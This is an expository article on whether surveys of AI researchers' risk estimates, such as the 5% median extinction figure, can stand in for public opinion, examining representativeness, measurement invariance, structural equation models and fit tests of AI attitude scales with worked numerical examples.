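# Can expert estimates of AI risk stand in for public opinion? Measurement invariance and representativeness

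## What it would mean for experts to stand in for the public

Public debate about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) relies heavily on surveys. Some are surveys of specialists, mostly people who build or study AI systems, and others are surveys of samples of the general public. In survey research, a proxy is a group or measure whose results are used in place of answers from a group that was not surveyed. Experts become a proxy for the public when a reader treats their answers as showing what people in general think about AI.

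The best-known expert figure is a 5% chance of human extinction. It comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, for which 2,778 researchers with recent papers at six leading AI venues answered a long questionnaire in October 2023. Grace and colleagues told them to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100 percentage points among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median respondent put 5 points on the worst outcome. Gizmodo reported this under the headline *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*. The Independent's video item *Chance that AI could cause humans to go extinct, scientists say* added that 48% of participants saw a 5% chance of extinction or something equally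 bad. In the paper, 58% of all respondents gave such outcomes at least a 5% chance, and the 48% applies only to respondents who thought good outcomes likelier than bad.

The 5% median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers is the middle answer, not a figure the researchers agreed on, and nobody outside the field was asked. The mean was 9%, and 38% of respondents gave the worst outcome at least a 10% chance. Even so, the survey is used as a benchmark for other groups. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a March 2026 survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk about existential risk from AI, meaning human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. It compares the audience's probabilities with those of the AI researchers, and uses polls of students and the general public only to compare views on how high a priority the problem should have. Expert answers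 would have to be checked against the public's before they could stand in for them.

### Probabilities, ratings and policy preferences

Whether experts can stand in for the public depends heavily on what respondents were asked. Surveys on AI collect probabilities (how likely an event is), ratings (how dangerous, how useful, and how good or bad overall) and policy preferences (what governments or companies should do). In this literature, the three ratings are often called perceived risk, perceived benefit and attributed value.

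Unlike a rating, a probability has a unit and can in principle be scored against what happens. In a September 2026 poll covered in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), about two-thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate risk. Although that sounds far more alarming than 5%, a person can hold both views, since few people would call an aircraft safe if it had a 5% chance of crashing. Ratings also mix likelihood with severity. When researchers rated how much concern eleven AI scenarios deserve in a survey by Grace and colleagues, 86% chose "substantial" or "extreme" for the spread of false information. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that the answers cannot show whether respondents thought a scenario especially likely or especially disastrous.

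Policy preferences do not follow from either. In the 2023 survey of researchers, 35% said that slower AI progress would make them most optimistic for humanity's future, 27% chose the current speed and 39% chose faster progress. The median respondent gave extinction-level outcomes a 5% chance, yet there was no majority for slowing down. Expert opinion may have shifted since. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a newer survey favour slowing or stopping frontier development. That would bring them near the American public. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, collected five national polls in which between 55% and 77% of adults said that AI is moving too fast or should slow down. However, each pollster worded the question differently,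 and people can think AI is moving too fast without demanding that it slow down. Wanting AI to slow down is also different from wanting it to stop, a distinction that CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* makes in its headline.

People can also want the same policy while disagreeing about the danger. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) cites a comparison of US voters with AI experts in which both groups favoured regulation, but the voters thought society-wide risks were more likely and more severe.

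A percentage reported as experts' probability of an event may actually be their forecast of colleagues' opinions. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a fixed panel of people who repeatedly give numerical forecasts on set questions about AI. Its report first presented one result as the experts' probability of rapid AI progress by 2030. According to a commenter under *Introducing LEAP*, the institute restored the original question's wording after readers objected. That question asked what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that the rapid scenario fits best, and the average expert's forecast was 23%.

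### Three claims that are easy to run together

Someone who cites experts in an argument about AI may mean that experts' views predict what the public would say, that experts are closer to the truth than the public, or that experts are entitled to decide on the public's behalf. Any one of these can be true without the others.

Suppose a city is considering handing its traffic lights to an AI system, and that 2 in every 100 cities that have done so had a serious failure within a year. Engineers put the chance of such a failure at 2% and residents put it at 20%. The engineers are right, but anyone who used their estimate to measure what residents believe would be wrong by a factor of ten. If the engineers also said 20%, their estimate would match local opinion exactly but would no longer be accurate. In neither case do the forecasts determine who may decide. If the city's charter leaves traffic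 safety to a board of engineers, the board may decide whatever the forecasts were, and if the charter requires a referendum, an accurate forecast does not entitle the engineers to skip it.

The claim that experts can predict public opinion could mean that their own answers resemble the public's, or that they are good at guessing what other people think. A survey of experts' own views can serve as a proxy only in the first case. Many AI researchers doubt that their views resemble the public's. When Grace and colleagues asked how far people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstandings of AI research, 55% of the researchers surveyed said "to a large extent" or "almost entirely".

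The claim about accuracy is hard to test for the events that worry people most. Nobody will score forecasts of extinction, and the survey paper warns against treating experts' predictions as a reliable guide to the truth. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10–20%, has called such numbers wild guesses (Scribner, 2026, *Here's how AI could kill us all*).

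### The argument for a proxy

The case for using expert answers in place of public ones rests on four premises:

1. The questions measure the same thing in experts and in the public.
2. Each sample represents the population that it is meant to describe.
3. The experts' answers match the public's, or differ from them by a known and stable amount.
4. Where the answers are to guide decisions, such a match gives experts standing to speak for the people nobody asked.

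A pollster who only wants to estimate public opinion needs just the first three premises. A government that wants to consult experts instead of the public also needs premise 4. None of the four premises requires the experts to be right about AI.

Premise 1 is measurement invariance, which means that people with the same attitude give the same answers on average, whichever group they belong to. Without it, two groups may have the same average answer but different attitudes.

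Premise 2 concerns representativeness, meaning how closely a sample matches its population on whatever affects the answers. A sample of experts can be unrepresentative as easily as a sample of the public. About 15% of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues contacted took part, and some AI researchers quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* worried that the results leaned towards alarm. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, replies in its *FAQ* that respondents who had given the subject little or no thought produced the same 5% median. That is a good answer to the charge that worried people were overrepresented in the survey, but it doesn't show whether AI researchers resemble anyone else.

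The problem with premise 3 is that measuring the gap requires polling the public. A proxy therefore saves work only if the gap stays the same between polls, and is the same on questions that only the experts answered as on those that both groups answered. Often the gap differs between questions. In a Pew Research Center study, 56% of AI experts and 58% of the US public worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, according to Communications of the ACM's *What Do You Think About AI?*. The experts would have been an excellent proxy on that question. But in the same study, 15% of experts and 51% of the public said that the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited.

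Premise 4 concerns a different subject, which is whether experts may decide for the public. A woman whose neighbour has voted exactly as she did at every election has not given him the right to cast her ballot. Someone could defend expert decision-making on other grounds, such as competence or legal delegation, but that defence would not depend on whether expert and public answers match.

### Level, order and spread

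"Match" in premise 3 can mean that two groups have the same average answers (level), rank a set of risks the same way (order), or have the same amount of disagreement among their members (spread). The invented ratings below, on a scale from 0 (no risk) to 100 (extreme risk), agree perfectly in order but differ widely in level.

| Scenario | Experts' average | Public's average | Rank in both groups |
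|---|---|---|---|
| AI spreads false information | 62 | 81 | 1 |
| AI replaces many workers | 48 | 74 | 2 |
| AI makes hiring less fair | 35 | 52 | 3 |
| AI escapes human control | 20 | 45 | 4 |

An agency with money for only one problem would choose false information whether it used the expert or the public ratings. But an agency that acts on every risk rated above 50 would act on one problem if it used the expert ratings and three if it used the public ratings. Adding a fixed correction to the expert ratings would not fully solve this, because the gap between the two groups ranges from 17 to 26 points.

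In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) asked 119 academic AI experts and 1,100 members of the German public to judge how likely 71 AI developments were within ten years. The two groups' average judgements correlated at 0.73 across the topics, so they largely agreed on which developments were likelier, but the experts' overall average was 25.2% and the public's 12.7% on a scale from −100% to +100%. A correlation of that size also allows large exceptions, and one of them was the statement that AI will destroy humanity, which the public thought likelier than the experts did.

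Expert and public estimates can differ in their spread, which is the first thing headlines leave out. If every expert answers 50 and the public divides evenly between 10 and 90, both groups average 50, but no member of the public gave that answer. Experts' own estimates of catastrophe vary widely. Scribner's list ranges from 99.99%, the estimate of the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, to the view of Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, that AI doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Some of this variation arises because "doom" means extinction to some people and loss of control over society to others.

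### The psychometric approach to risk perception

Researchers in the tradition behind most AI rating surveys found long ago that people disagree about what risk words mean. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed inferring acceptable risk from the dangers that society already tolerated. The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein preferred to ask people. In *How safe is safe enough?*, a 1978 study, 76 members of the League of Women Voters, a US civic organisation, gave numerical judgements of the risk, acceptable risk and benefit of 30 activities and technologies. They also rated qualities of each hazard, such as how much dread it evokes, how familiar it is, and whether people can control it or choose to face it.

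Many of these qualities go together. In *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein used factor analysis, which condenses many correlated ratings into a few dimensions, and repeatedly found two main ones. The first, dread, is high for hazards that seem uncontrollable, fatal and potentially catastrophic. The second reflects how poorly people understand a risk. Among lay people, the dread dimension was the best predictor of perceived risk. Across 30 hazards, perceived risk correlated at 0.71 with the severity of the consequences, 0.68 with dread rated on its own, and 0.05 with familiarity. But among people judging the same hazard, the correlation between dread and perceived risk averaged only 0.19, so a pattern across topics is weak evidence about how individuals think.

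Slovic and colleagues also compared lay groups with experts. League members and college students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of the 30 items, while experts ranked it twentieth. League members ranked X-rays twenty-second, and experts ranked them seventh. Across the whole list, the published ranks correlate at about 0.59 between League members and experts, and at about 0.82 between League members and students. The experts' risk ratings followed annual deaths, while lay ratings also reflected catastrophic potential and the threat to future generations. Lay people who were asked to estimate annual deaths came fairly close to the technical estimates, so ignorance of the death tolls does not explain the difference. On that evidence, premise 1 fails for the plain word "risk". The problem may be worse for AI, because human extinction has no annual death toll on which experts could base their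 ratings.

Ratings of risk and benefit are also related. The 1978 study found little systematic relationship between them across its 30 items, but later studies usually find a negative one, meaning that people who think a technology is useful tend to think it is safe. *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (2022) also found a strong negative relationship across three technologies. For AI, Brauner and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 among the public and −0.30 among experts. The public's risk ratings may therefore reflect general feelings about AI more than experts' ratings on the same scale do.

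### Who gets called an AI expert

Giancarlo Pasquini of Pew told Communications of the ACM that there is "no definitive source of who is an AI expert". Pew recruited 1,013 authors and presenters from AI conferences and deliberately included people who work on business, social and ethical questions. Grace and colleagues required publications at technical venues. Brauner and colleagues required basic knowledge and more than a year in the field, and only 9 of their 119 experts described themselves as recognised authorities. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) included graduate students and sorted its 111 respondents into safety researchers, academics and industry professionals.

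Experts' views vary with their employers as well as their credentials. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers and found the academics more sceptical of explosive growth in AI capabilities than those at leading AI companies. A survey that recruits mainly through universities will therefore produce a different "expert view" from one that recruits through companies.

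Superforecasters are people who made unusually accurate forecasts in past tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes selecting them on this record, with no test of what they know about AI. In a 2022 study that Grace and colleagues summarise, superforecasters gave a median probability of 0.38% that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, while AI experts gave 3% and specialists in existential risk gave 4.75%. The press describes all three groups as experts, and an editor who chose the superforecasters' figure would have reported a risk less than a tenth as large as the existential-risk specialists' estimate.

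## When answers from two groups measure the same thing

The gap between the average expert answer and the average public answer measures a difference in attitude only if the question works the same way in both groups. This condition is premise 1 of the argument for using experts as a proxy for the public, and survey researchers examine it with a model of how attitudes produce answers.

### From attitude to answer

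Nobody can observe directly how dangerous another person thinks AI is. Researchers therefore treat perceived risk as a latent variable, an attitude that they infer from answers to several questions. Suppose respondents rate their agreement with "AI is a danger to society" from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely). The usual model for a question like this is:

answer = intercept + loading × attitude + error

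The intercept is the answer expected from someone whose attitude is at zero. The factor loading is how much the expected answer changes when the attitude changes by one unit. The error is everything else that affects this answer, such as a misread word. If the intercept is 2.0 and the loading is 1.0, a person whose attitude is 1.0 has an expected answer of 3.0. If the error is +1, she ticks 4.

The attitude has no natural zero or unit, so analysts choose them, often by setting one group's average attitude to 0 and its variance to 1. They then estimate the loadings from how the answers vary together. Under the model, errors on different questions are unrelated, so two answers covary only because both depend on the attitude. If the attitude's variance is 1, the covariance of two answers equals the product of their loadings. Suppose the covariance is 0.48 for questions A and B, 0.40 for A and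 C, and 0.30 for B and C. The square of A's loading is then 0.48 × 0.40 / 0.30 = 0.64, so A's loading is 0.8, which makes B's 0.6 and C's 0.5.

A structural equation model (SEM) adds equations that relate latent variables to each other. For attitudes to AI, one such equation might be:

attributed value = constant + b₁ × perceived risk + b₂ × perceived benefit + disturbance

The numbers b₁ and b₂ are path coefficients. If b₁ is −0.6, attributed value falls by 0.6 when perceived risk rises by one unit and perceived benefit stays the same. The disturbance is the part of attributed value that perceived risk and perceived benefit do not explain.

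In a multi-group SEM, each group can have its own value for every parameter, and the analyst decides which values to hold equal. The statistician Karl Jöreskog extended factor models to several groups in 1971, and the method is now the main tool for checking comparability, according to a review by Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2023), *Measurement invariance in the social sciences*. Because errors average out to zero in a large group, a group's average answer is:

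average answer = group's intercept + group's loading × group's average attitude

Experts and the public can give different average answers because their attitudes, intercepts or loadings differ. Only the difference in attitudes matters when comparing their opinions.

### The levels of invariance

Tse, Lai and Zhang (2023), in *Does strict invariance matter?*, give the formal definition of measurement invariance:

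P(answer | attitude, group) = P(answer | attitude)

A survey question is invariant if, once you know how worried a person is, learning that she is an AI expert tells you nothing more about how she will answer. Leitgöb and colleagues warn against confusing comparable scores with equal ones. A question could be invariant even if experts were far less worried than everyone else.

The definition covers the whole distribution of answers, which is more than many comparisons need. Researchers therefore distinguish levels of invariance, a scheme that goes back to Meredith (1993), *Measurement invariance, factor analysis and factorial invariance*.

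| Level | What is equal in both groups | What an analyst may compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions reflect which attitude | The pattern of factors |
| Metric | Also the loadings | Also covariances and path coefficients |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Also average attitudes (latent means) |
| Strict | Also the variances of the errors | Also observed scores and their variances |

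Configural invariance would fail if the public's worries about jobs, surveillance and loss of control all reflected one attitude to AI, while experts had separate attitudes to present and future harms. A single score for "perceived risk" would then describe the public but not the experts. Even if configural invariance holds, it is not enough alone to justify comparing how much risk the two groups perceive.

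Metric invariance means that a one-unit change in attitude corresponds to the same change in answers in both groups, so analysts may compare path coefficients in their original units. It does not by itself make standardised coefficients comparable, because those also depend on how much attitudes vary within each group. Leitgöb and colleagues say that metric invariance allows analysts to compare how age relates to an attitude across countries, but this holds only if age affects the answers through the attitude alone. If older respondents agree more with a statement about job loss because of their own job prospects, the comparison may mislead even when the loadings are equal.

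Scalar invariance lets researchers compare average attitudes, which is what most people want from a survey of experts and the public. Researchers disagree about whether to require strict invariance as well. Leitgöb and colleagues note that strict invariance does not directly affect comparisons of latent variables, and that most applied studies do not check it. Wu, Li and Zumbo treat it as necessary for assuming that a measure captures the same thing in two groups.

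The disagreement partly depends on whether the analyst is comparing latent attitudes or raw answers. The variance of raw answers includes the variance of the errors, so a group can look more divided merely because its members answer less consistently. Tse and colleagues show that scalar invariance would be enough to compare raw averages if people could answer with any number, but it is not enough on a scale from 1 to 5, because respondents have to turn a continuous inclination into one of a few categories.

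Suppose everyone in both groups has the same attitude, but normally distributed errors vary their inclination to agree with an extreme statement. The average inclination is 0, and people agree only if theirs is above 1. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1, about 16% agree. If the standard deviation is 2, about 31% do. A statement that AI will destroy humanity could therefore get more support from the public than from experts just because people who have never considered the question answer it more erratically.

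Tse and colleagues also simulated 1,000 answers to a seven-question scale on which women's and men's attitudes differed by 0.2 and their error variances differed on three questions. A test on the raw averages missed the difference in attitudes, but a comparison of latent means detected it. In other simulations, unequal error variances led tests to detect nonexistent differences up to about a fifth of the time, compared with the usual tolerance of 5%.

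### Three worked examples

The invented examples below treat answers on the 1 to 5 scale as ordinary numbers and ignore errors. In example (c), the attitude rises from 1.0 to 2.0 in both groups.

| Example | Group | Intercept | Loading | Attitude | Average answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) False gap | Public | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| (a) False gap | Experts | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| (b) Hidden gap | Public | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
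| (b) Hidden gap | Experts | 2.6 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| (c) Unequal loadings | Public | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0, then 2.0 | 3.0, then 4.0 |
| (c) Unequal loadings | Experts | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.0, then 2.0 | 2.5, then 3.0 |

In example (a), the public and the experts are equally worried, but their average answers differ by 0.6. This could happen if experts reserve the word "danger" for failures that engineers have documented, and so give lower numbers than the public at the same level of worry. A newspaper would wrongly report that experts are calmer than the public.

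Example (b) is more misleading for anyone looking for a proxy, because the two averages match exactly. The experts are less worried, but their higher intercept makes up the difference. Perhaps the question mentions errors in AI systems, and experts agree because they know from their work that such errors occur, whether or not these worry them. The experts would seem an ideal stand-in for the public, but the next question, with no mention of errors, would produce a gap of 0.6.

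In example (c), the same rise in attitude adds a full point to the public's average but only half a point to the experts'. No fixed adjustment can correct for this, because the gap between experts and members of the public with the same attitude depends on what that attitude is. The gap is zero at an attitude of 0, half a point at 1.0 and a full point at 2.0.

Unequal loadings also distort path coefficients. Suppose that in both groups attributed value falls by 0.6 for each unit of perceived risk, but experts' answers to the risk question rise by only 0.5 when their perceived risk rises by one unit. An analyst who uses the raw answers will calculate a coefficient of −0.6 / 0.5 = −1.2 for experts, and risk will appear to matter twice as much to them as to the public. If the unequal loading were instead on the question about value, the coefficient would be −0.3, half its true size. In simulations,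 Guenole and Brown (2014), in *The consequences of ignoring measurement invariance for path coefficients*, likewise overestimated one group's coefficients when they ignored that group's lower loadings on the predictor.

### Why questions about AI are a hard case

Experts and the public may have different things in mind when a survey asks about "AI". Someone who uses a chatbot to write letters may think of that chatbot, while a researcher may think of a class of methods that also includes fraud detection, protein-structure prediction and route planning. If both believe that chatbots are risky and route planning is safe, they agree, but the researcher will give "AI" a lower risk rating. This is example (a) if the difference is constant. It could also be example (c), because a scandal about chatbots would change the lay person's rating more than the researcher's.

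The word "risk" also varies in meaning, as the hazard studies by Slovic and colleagues showed. It can mean the probability of harm, its severity or the dread it evokes. Two people with identical beliefs about what will happen could therefore give very different ratings to an improbable but horrifying scenario, with the higher rating coming from the person who takes "risk" to mean dread. The person who takes it to mean probability could give the higher rating to a frequent and mild harm, such as a wrong product recommendation. If two groups differed in this way, the gap between their intercepts would vary from one question to the next, which would change each group's ranking of the risks as well as the averages.

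Experts and lay people may also judge different aspects of the same scenario. If a survey asks about AI that selects job applicants, an engineer might consider whether the software would predict performance reliably, while an applicant might consider what it is like to have a machine reject her without explanation. Better information about error rates would change the engineer's rating but might not change the applicant's.

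These are reasons to suspect a problem, but only data can show whether it occurs with a particular set of questions. Intercepts can differ even between samples of ordinary adults. For example, scalar invariance failed when Talik, Talik and Grassini compared Polish, British and American answers to a four-question scale of attitudes to AI. An AI researcher and a randomly chosen adult arguably differ more in background than adults from two of those countries do.

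### Single questions and probabilities

An analyst can detect example (a) only if the survey asks other questions about the same attitude. Suppose it has four questions on perceived risk, all with loadings of 1.0. Experts score 0.6 lower than the public on one question and match the public on the other three. A difference in attitude would have lowered experts' scores on all four, so the question with the gap is probably the one that works differently for the two groups.

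This reasoning does not work with a single question. Each group provides only an average and a variance, but there are five unknowns: the intercept, the loading, the error variance, and the average and variance of the attitude. The experts' average of 2.4 fits an intercept of 1.4 and an attitude of 1.0, as in example (a). It fits an intercept of 2.0 and an attitude of 0.4 equally well, in which case the gap between the groups reflects a real difference in attitude. Surveying ten thousand more experts would make the average more precise but would not show which explanation is correct.

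Surveys that cover many AI topics run into this problem because few respondents would answer four questions about each of 71 developments. Researchers can treat the 71 ratings as indicators of one general attitude to AI and test that, but the test would not show whether any particular topic means the same to both groups. They can investigate this more directly by asking respondents what they had in mind. Leitgöb and colleagues recommend cognitive interviews before a survey and "web probing" within it, where respondents explain in their own words how they understood a question. If most experts wrote about methods and most lay people about chatbots, researchers could tell without a factor model that the two groups had understood the question differently.

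Probability questions require a different idea of invariance. A probability already has a zero and a unit, and the researcher wants to measure the respondent's belief about an event rather than a broader attitude. Two groups' answers are comparable if both groups have the same event in mind and use numbers in the same way.

Two people are estimating the same event only if they have the same outcome, deadline and conditions in mind. Grace and colleagues' extinction question is based on the assumption that machines will one day outdo people at every task. A member of the public who ignored that assumption would be estimating a different event, even if she read the same sentence as the experts.

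Two groups use numbers in the same way if equal beliefs lead them to report equal percentages. One person may write 50% to mean that she has no idea, and another may write 5% for anything he considers very unlikely, whether he would bet at odds of 20 to 1 or 2,000 to 1. The answer format can add to such differences. The measurement model can still illustrate them. If respondents report their beliefs faithfully, the intercept is 0 and the loading is 1. A group that pulls every belief halfway towards 50% has an intercept of 25 percentage points and a loading of 0.5, so it reports a belief of 2% as 26%. Researchers can check for this with probabilities, though not with ratings, by asking about events whose probability is known, such as a run of heads from a fair coin. The check is indirect, since someone who handles coin tosses well may still treat extinction differently.

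### The dispute over whether invariance is necessary

Most specialists in comparative surveys hold that researchers must establish scalar invariance before comparing averages. Leitgöb and colleagues write that invariance "simply guarantees" that measures are comparable, and borrow another researcher's image of comparing chopsticks with forks. In example (a), the kind of case they have in mind, the intercepts differ, so comparing raw averages gives the wrong answer. An analyst following the standard procedure would correctly distrust that comparison, provided there were enough other questions to detect the difference in intercepts.

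*Against the Mainstream* (Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert, 2023) argues that this demand does more harm than good. It defends a position taken in *Non-Invariance? An Overstated Problem with Misconceived Causes* (Welzel et al., 2021), partly by arguing that failures of invariance often result from the arithmetic of scales with fixed end points. On a scale from 1 to 5, a group that averages 3.0 can have a variance of up to 4.0, but a group that averages 4.8 cannot exceed 0.76, because nearly everyone has to be at the top. Answers that vary less also covary less, so the second group's loadings look smaller even if its members understand the questions perfectly.

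That could matter for AI items on which most of the public chooses the highest number. It doesn't apply to example (a), where the averages are 3.0 and 2.4, both far from the ends of the scale. The two groups' attitudes are also equal in that example, so no real difference between them could have produced the unequal intercepts.

Welzel's other main argument, made in *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism* (2016), is that scholars throw out useful measures for lack of "internal coherence" even when these have strong "external linkages", meaning that they correlate as expected with other things. Welzel and colleagues use the example of the Emancipative Values Index, which measures support for personal freedom and equality. They report that its failures of invariance don't affect how well it explains and predicts other variables.

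Testing a measure by its external linkages is reasonable for many purposes, but the usual version of the test fails on example (a). Adding 0.6 to every expert's answer leaves every correlation among the experts unchanged. A measure could therefore predict support for regulation very well within each group even if the difference between the two averages were entirely spurious. To catch the problem this way, a researcher would need an outcome on which equal worry leads to equal behaviour in both groups, such as how much people would pay to avoid an AI-controlled taxi. If experts who answer 2.4 would pay as much as lay people who answer 3.0, that would be evidence of a false gap. However, experts may also know more about the taxi, in which case the payment question has its own invariance problem.

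Bratt (2025), *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach*, presents both sides of the exchange and tests some of the claims on data from the European Social Survey. According to Bratt, Welzel and his co-authors also argue that averaging over many people removes most measurement error and even resolves non-invariance among individuals. Bratt accepts this for random error but objects that averaging does not help with systematic error. Example (a) supports his objection, because the experts' average converges on 2.4 as their number grows, whereas comparability with the public would require 3.0.

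Bart Meuleman and colleagues firmly defended invariance testing in their reply to Welzel, and Ronald Fischer and colleagues did so in milder terms. Both replies used empirical examples to show that a measure can be biased even when it correlates with other variables as theory predicts. They are plainly right about example (a). Bratt points out that Meuleman's team rejects average scores for countries based on a study of individuals' scores, without addressing the claim that averaging changes the problem. That omission hardly matters for comparing experts with the public, because averaging does not remove a constant shift.

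A further objection is that the attitude in the model may not exist separately from the answers. Bratt gives the example of alcohol consumption, where adding up someone's beer, wine and spirits gives a sensible total even if people who drink more beer do not drink more wine. The total is defined by its parts and does not cause them. Welzel and his co-authors prefer to treat survey indices this way. If perceived risk is simply the sum of a person's risk ratings, then example (a) contains no false gap, because the experts' ratings are lower and there is no separate attitude for those ratings to misrepresent. This view is coherent, but it leaves open whether experts are as worried as the public. The same rating can reflect different levels of worry, just as two people can count their glasses of wine correctly and still mislead a doctor if one uses glasses twice the size.

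The methodologists Robitzsch and Lüdtke also reject the rule that invariance must be established before groups are compared, but for a different reason. Bratt reports that they think a statistical test cannot replace substantive arguments that the questions are equivalent, though they agree that testing helps researchers understand their data. In the four-question version of example (a), the experts score 0.6 lower on one question and the same on the other three, so the average gap is 0.15. But an analyst who gives the odd question its own intercept in each group, a form of partial invariance, finds no gap.

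Which of these is right depends on why the experts scored lower on that question. If they understood "danger" more narrowly, the difference has nothing to do with how worried they are, and the analyst should discount it. But if the question was about AI escaping human control, and experts find that less worrying than the public does, the difference is part of perceived risk, and removing it would hide a real disagreement. The model's fit is the same in both cases. This is a good argument against discarding questions mechanically, but it doesn't show that the groups can be compared without equivalence, because the analyst still has to decide what the question meant to each group. In example (a) as originally stated, it meant different things to them.

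Passing the test does not prove that the answers measure the same thing either. Suppose experts in the four-question survey scored 0.6 lower on every question because they avoid high numbers on any rating scale. The data would look the same as if experts were less worried by 0.6. The test would show equal loadings and intercepts, and the whole gap would appear to be a difference in attitudes.

Bratt found a real case of this kind. The European Social Survey normally uses face-to-face interviews, but during the COVID-19 pandemic nine of the 31 countries in its tenth round let people fill in the questionnaire themselves. In those countries, reported trust in other people and in political institutions was much lower than in the rounds before and after, probably because respondents no longer wanted to make a good impression on an interviewer. The invariance test did not detect this change. For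 trust in other people, it classed 6.9% of the parameters as differing between countries in that round, against 7.6% in the round before and 11.4% in the round after. Surveys of experts and the public also often differ in how they recruit and invite people, and sometimes in the form of interview.

The same study contains the best evidence for relaxing the rule. Across up to 39 countries, scalar invariance failed, yet simple country averages correlated at about 0.98 or more with scores from a model that adjusted for the failures. Even answers to a single question correlated with those scores at about 0.96. Raw averages are apparently good enough for ranking European countries by trust. The finding does not carry over to experts and the public, because a correlation across countries describes their order, while a comparison of two groups depends on a single gap. Bratt warns that a correlation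 of 0.98 can hide a large discrepancy for one or two countries. When he followed political trust within Belgium over time, the correlation dropped to 0.79.

Example (a) is harmless if a pollster only wants to predict the public's answers to that same question. A pollster who knows that experts score 0.6 lower on it can add 0.6 to their average, whatever the cause of the difference. The cause matters for a question that only the experts have answered. A difference in attitude would affect that question too, in proportion to its loading. A difference in how experts read the word "danger" would disappear if the new question did not use the word, and the pollster would then be adding 0.6 to an average that was already right.

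## How invariance is tested, and what tests of AI attitude scales have found

Researchers test invariance by fitting a series of models to two groups at once, each of which holds more parameters equal across the groups than the last. If the fit gets much worse when the intercepts are held equal, the intercepts probably differ between the groups. The main difficulty is deciding what counts as "much worse", which is hardest when one group is small, as samples of AI experts usually are.

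### The procedure step by step

In *Measuring attitudes toward artificial intelligence*, Li, Chong and colleagues (2026) translated the ATTARI-12 into Chinese. This scale has 12 statements about AI, such as "I look forward to future AI developments". The researchers gave it to 920 undergraduates at a regional university and tested whether it worked the same way for the 391 studying science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) as for the 529 studying the humanities and social sciences.

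Analysts usually begin by fitting the model to each group separately, because comparing the groups is pointless if it fits neither. Talik and colleagues did this with their Polish respondents before comparing them with British and American ones. A single attitude explained the Polish answers to all four questions well, provided that the model allowed the errors on two of them to correlate.

The next step is the configural model, which covers both groups and gives each its own loadings and intercepts. In Li and colleagues' version, one attitude explains responses to the six favourable statements and another explains responses to the six unfavourable ones. The basic measure of fit is the chi-square statistic (χ²), which grows with the distance between the model's predictions and the data, and with the number of respondents. Analysts compare it with the model's degrees of freedom, the number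 of observed quantities minus the number of parameters used to reproduce them. The twelve statements have 78 variances and covariances in each group, and the model uses 25 parameters to reproduce them, which leaves 53 degrees of freedom per group and 106 in all. If the model were exactly right, χ² would average about 106.

The metric model then makes the loadings equal, and the scalar model makes the intercepts equal as well. Li and colleagues obtained these results:

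| Model | Equal in both disciplines | χ² | Degrees of freedom | CFI | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | Pattern of factors | 227.39 | 106 | 0.948 | 0.050 |
| Metric | Also loadings | 240.48 | 116 | 0.947 | 0.048 |
| Scalar | Also intercepts | 261.50 | 126 | 0.942 | 0.048 |

Making the loadings equal for STEM students and other students raised χ² by 13.09 for 10 degrees of freedom. If the loadings are the same in both groups, chance produces a rise at least that large about 22% of the time, so this step gives no reason to think they differ. Making the intercepts equal as well raised χ² by another 21.02, again for 10 degrees of freedom. If the intercepts are the same, chance produces a rise at least that large only about 2% of the time. By the usual 5% standard, STEM students answer at least one statement differently from other students with the same attitude.

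Few researchers rely on this test alone, because its result depends heavily on sample size. If the underlying discrepancies stayed the same but there were a quarter as many students, the expected rise at the last step would be about 13, which is unremarkable. With four times the original number of students, it would be about 54, and the evidence against equal intercepts would look overwhelming.

The comparative fit index (CFI) depends less on sample size. It compares the model with a baseline in which no two questions are related:

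CFI = 1 − (χ² − df) / (χ²₀ − df₀)

Here df stands for degrees of freedom, and the subscript 0 marks the baseline. Li and colleagues' results imply a denominator of about 2,330. For the scalar model the numerator is 261.50 − 126 = 135.5, so CFI is 1 − 0.058 = 0.942. The other common index, the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA), measures misfit per degree of freedom, and lower values are better. For two groups with N respondents in total it is:

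RMSEA = √[2 × (χ² − df) / (df × (N − 1))]

Because each extra constraint adds a degree of freedom, RMSEA can improve even as χ² gets worse. This happened at the metric step.

The usual rule, based on simulations that Gordon Cheung and Roger Rensvold published in 2002, is that CFI should not fall by more than 0.010 from one model to the next. Fang Fang Chen's 2007 simulations added limits for other indices. RMSEA should not rise by more than 0.015. The SRMR, which summarises the gaps between observed and predicted correlations, should not rise by more than 0.030 at the metric step or 0.015 at the scalar step. Akhter and Shaheen (2026), in *AI adoption and student success among EFL learners*, applied Chen's limits to data from students in Pakistan.

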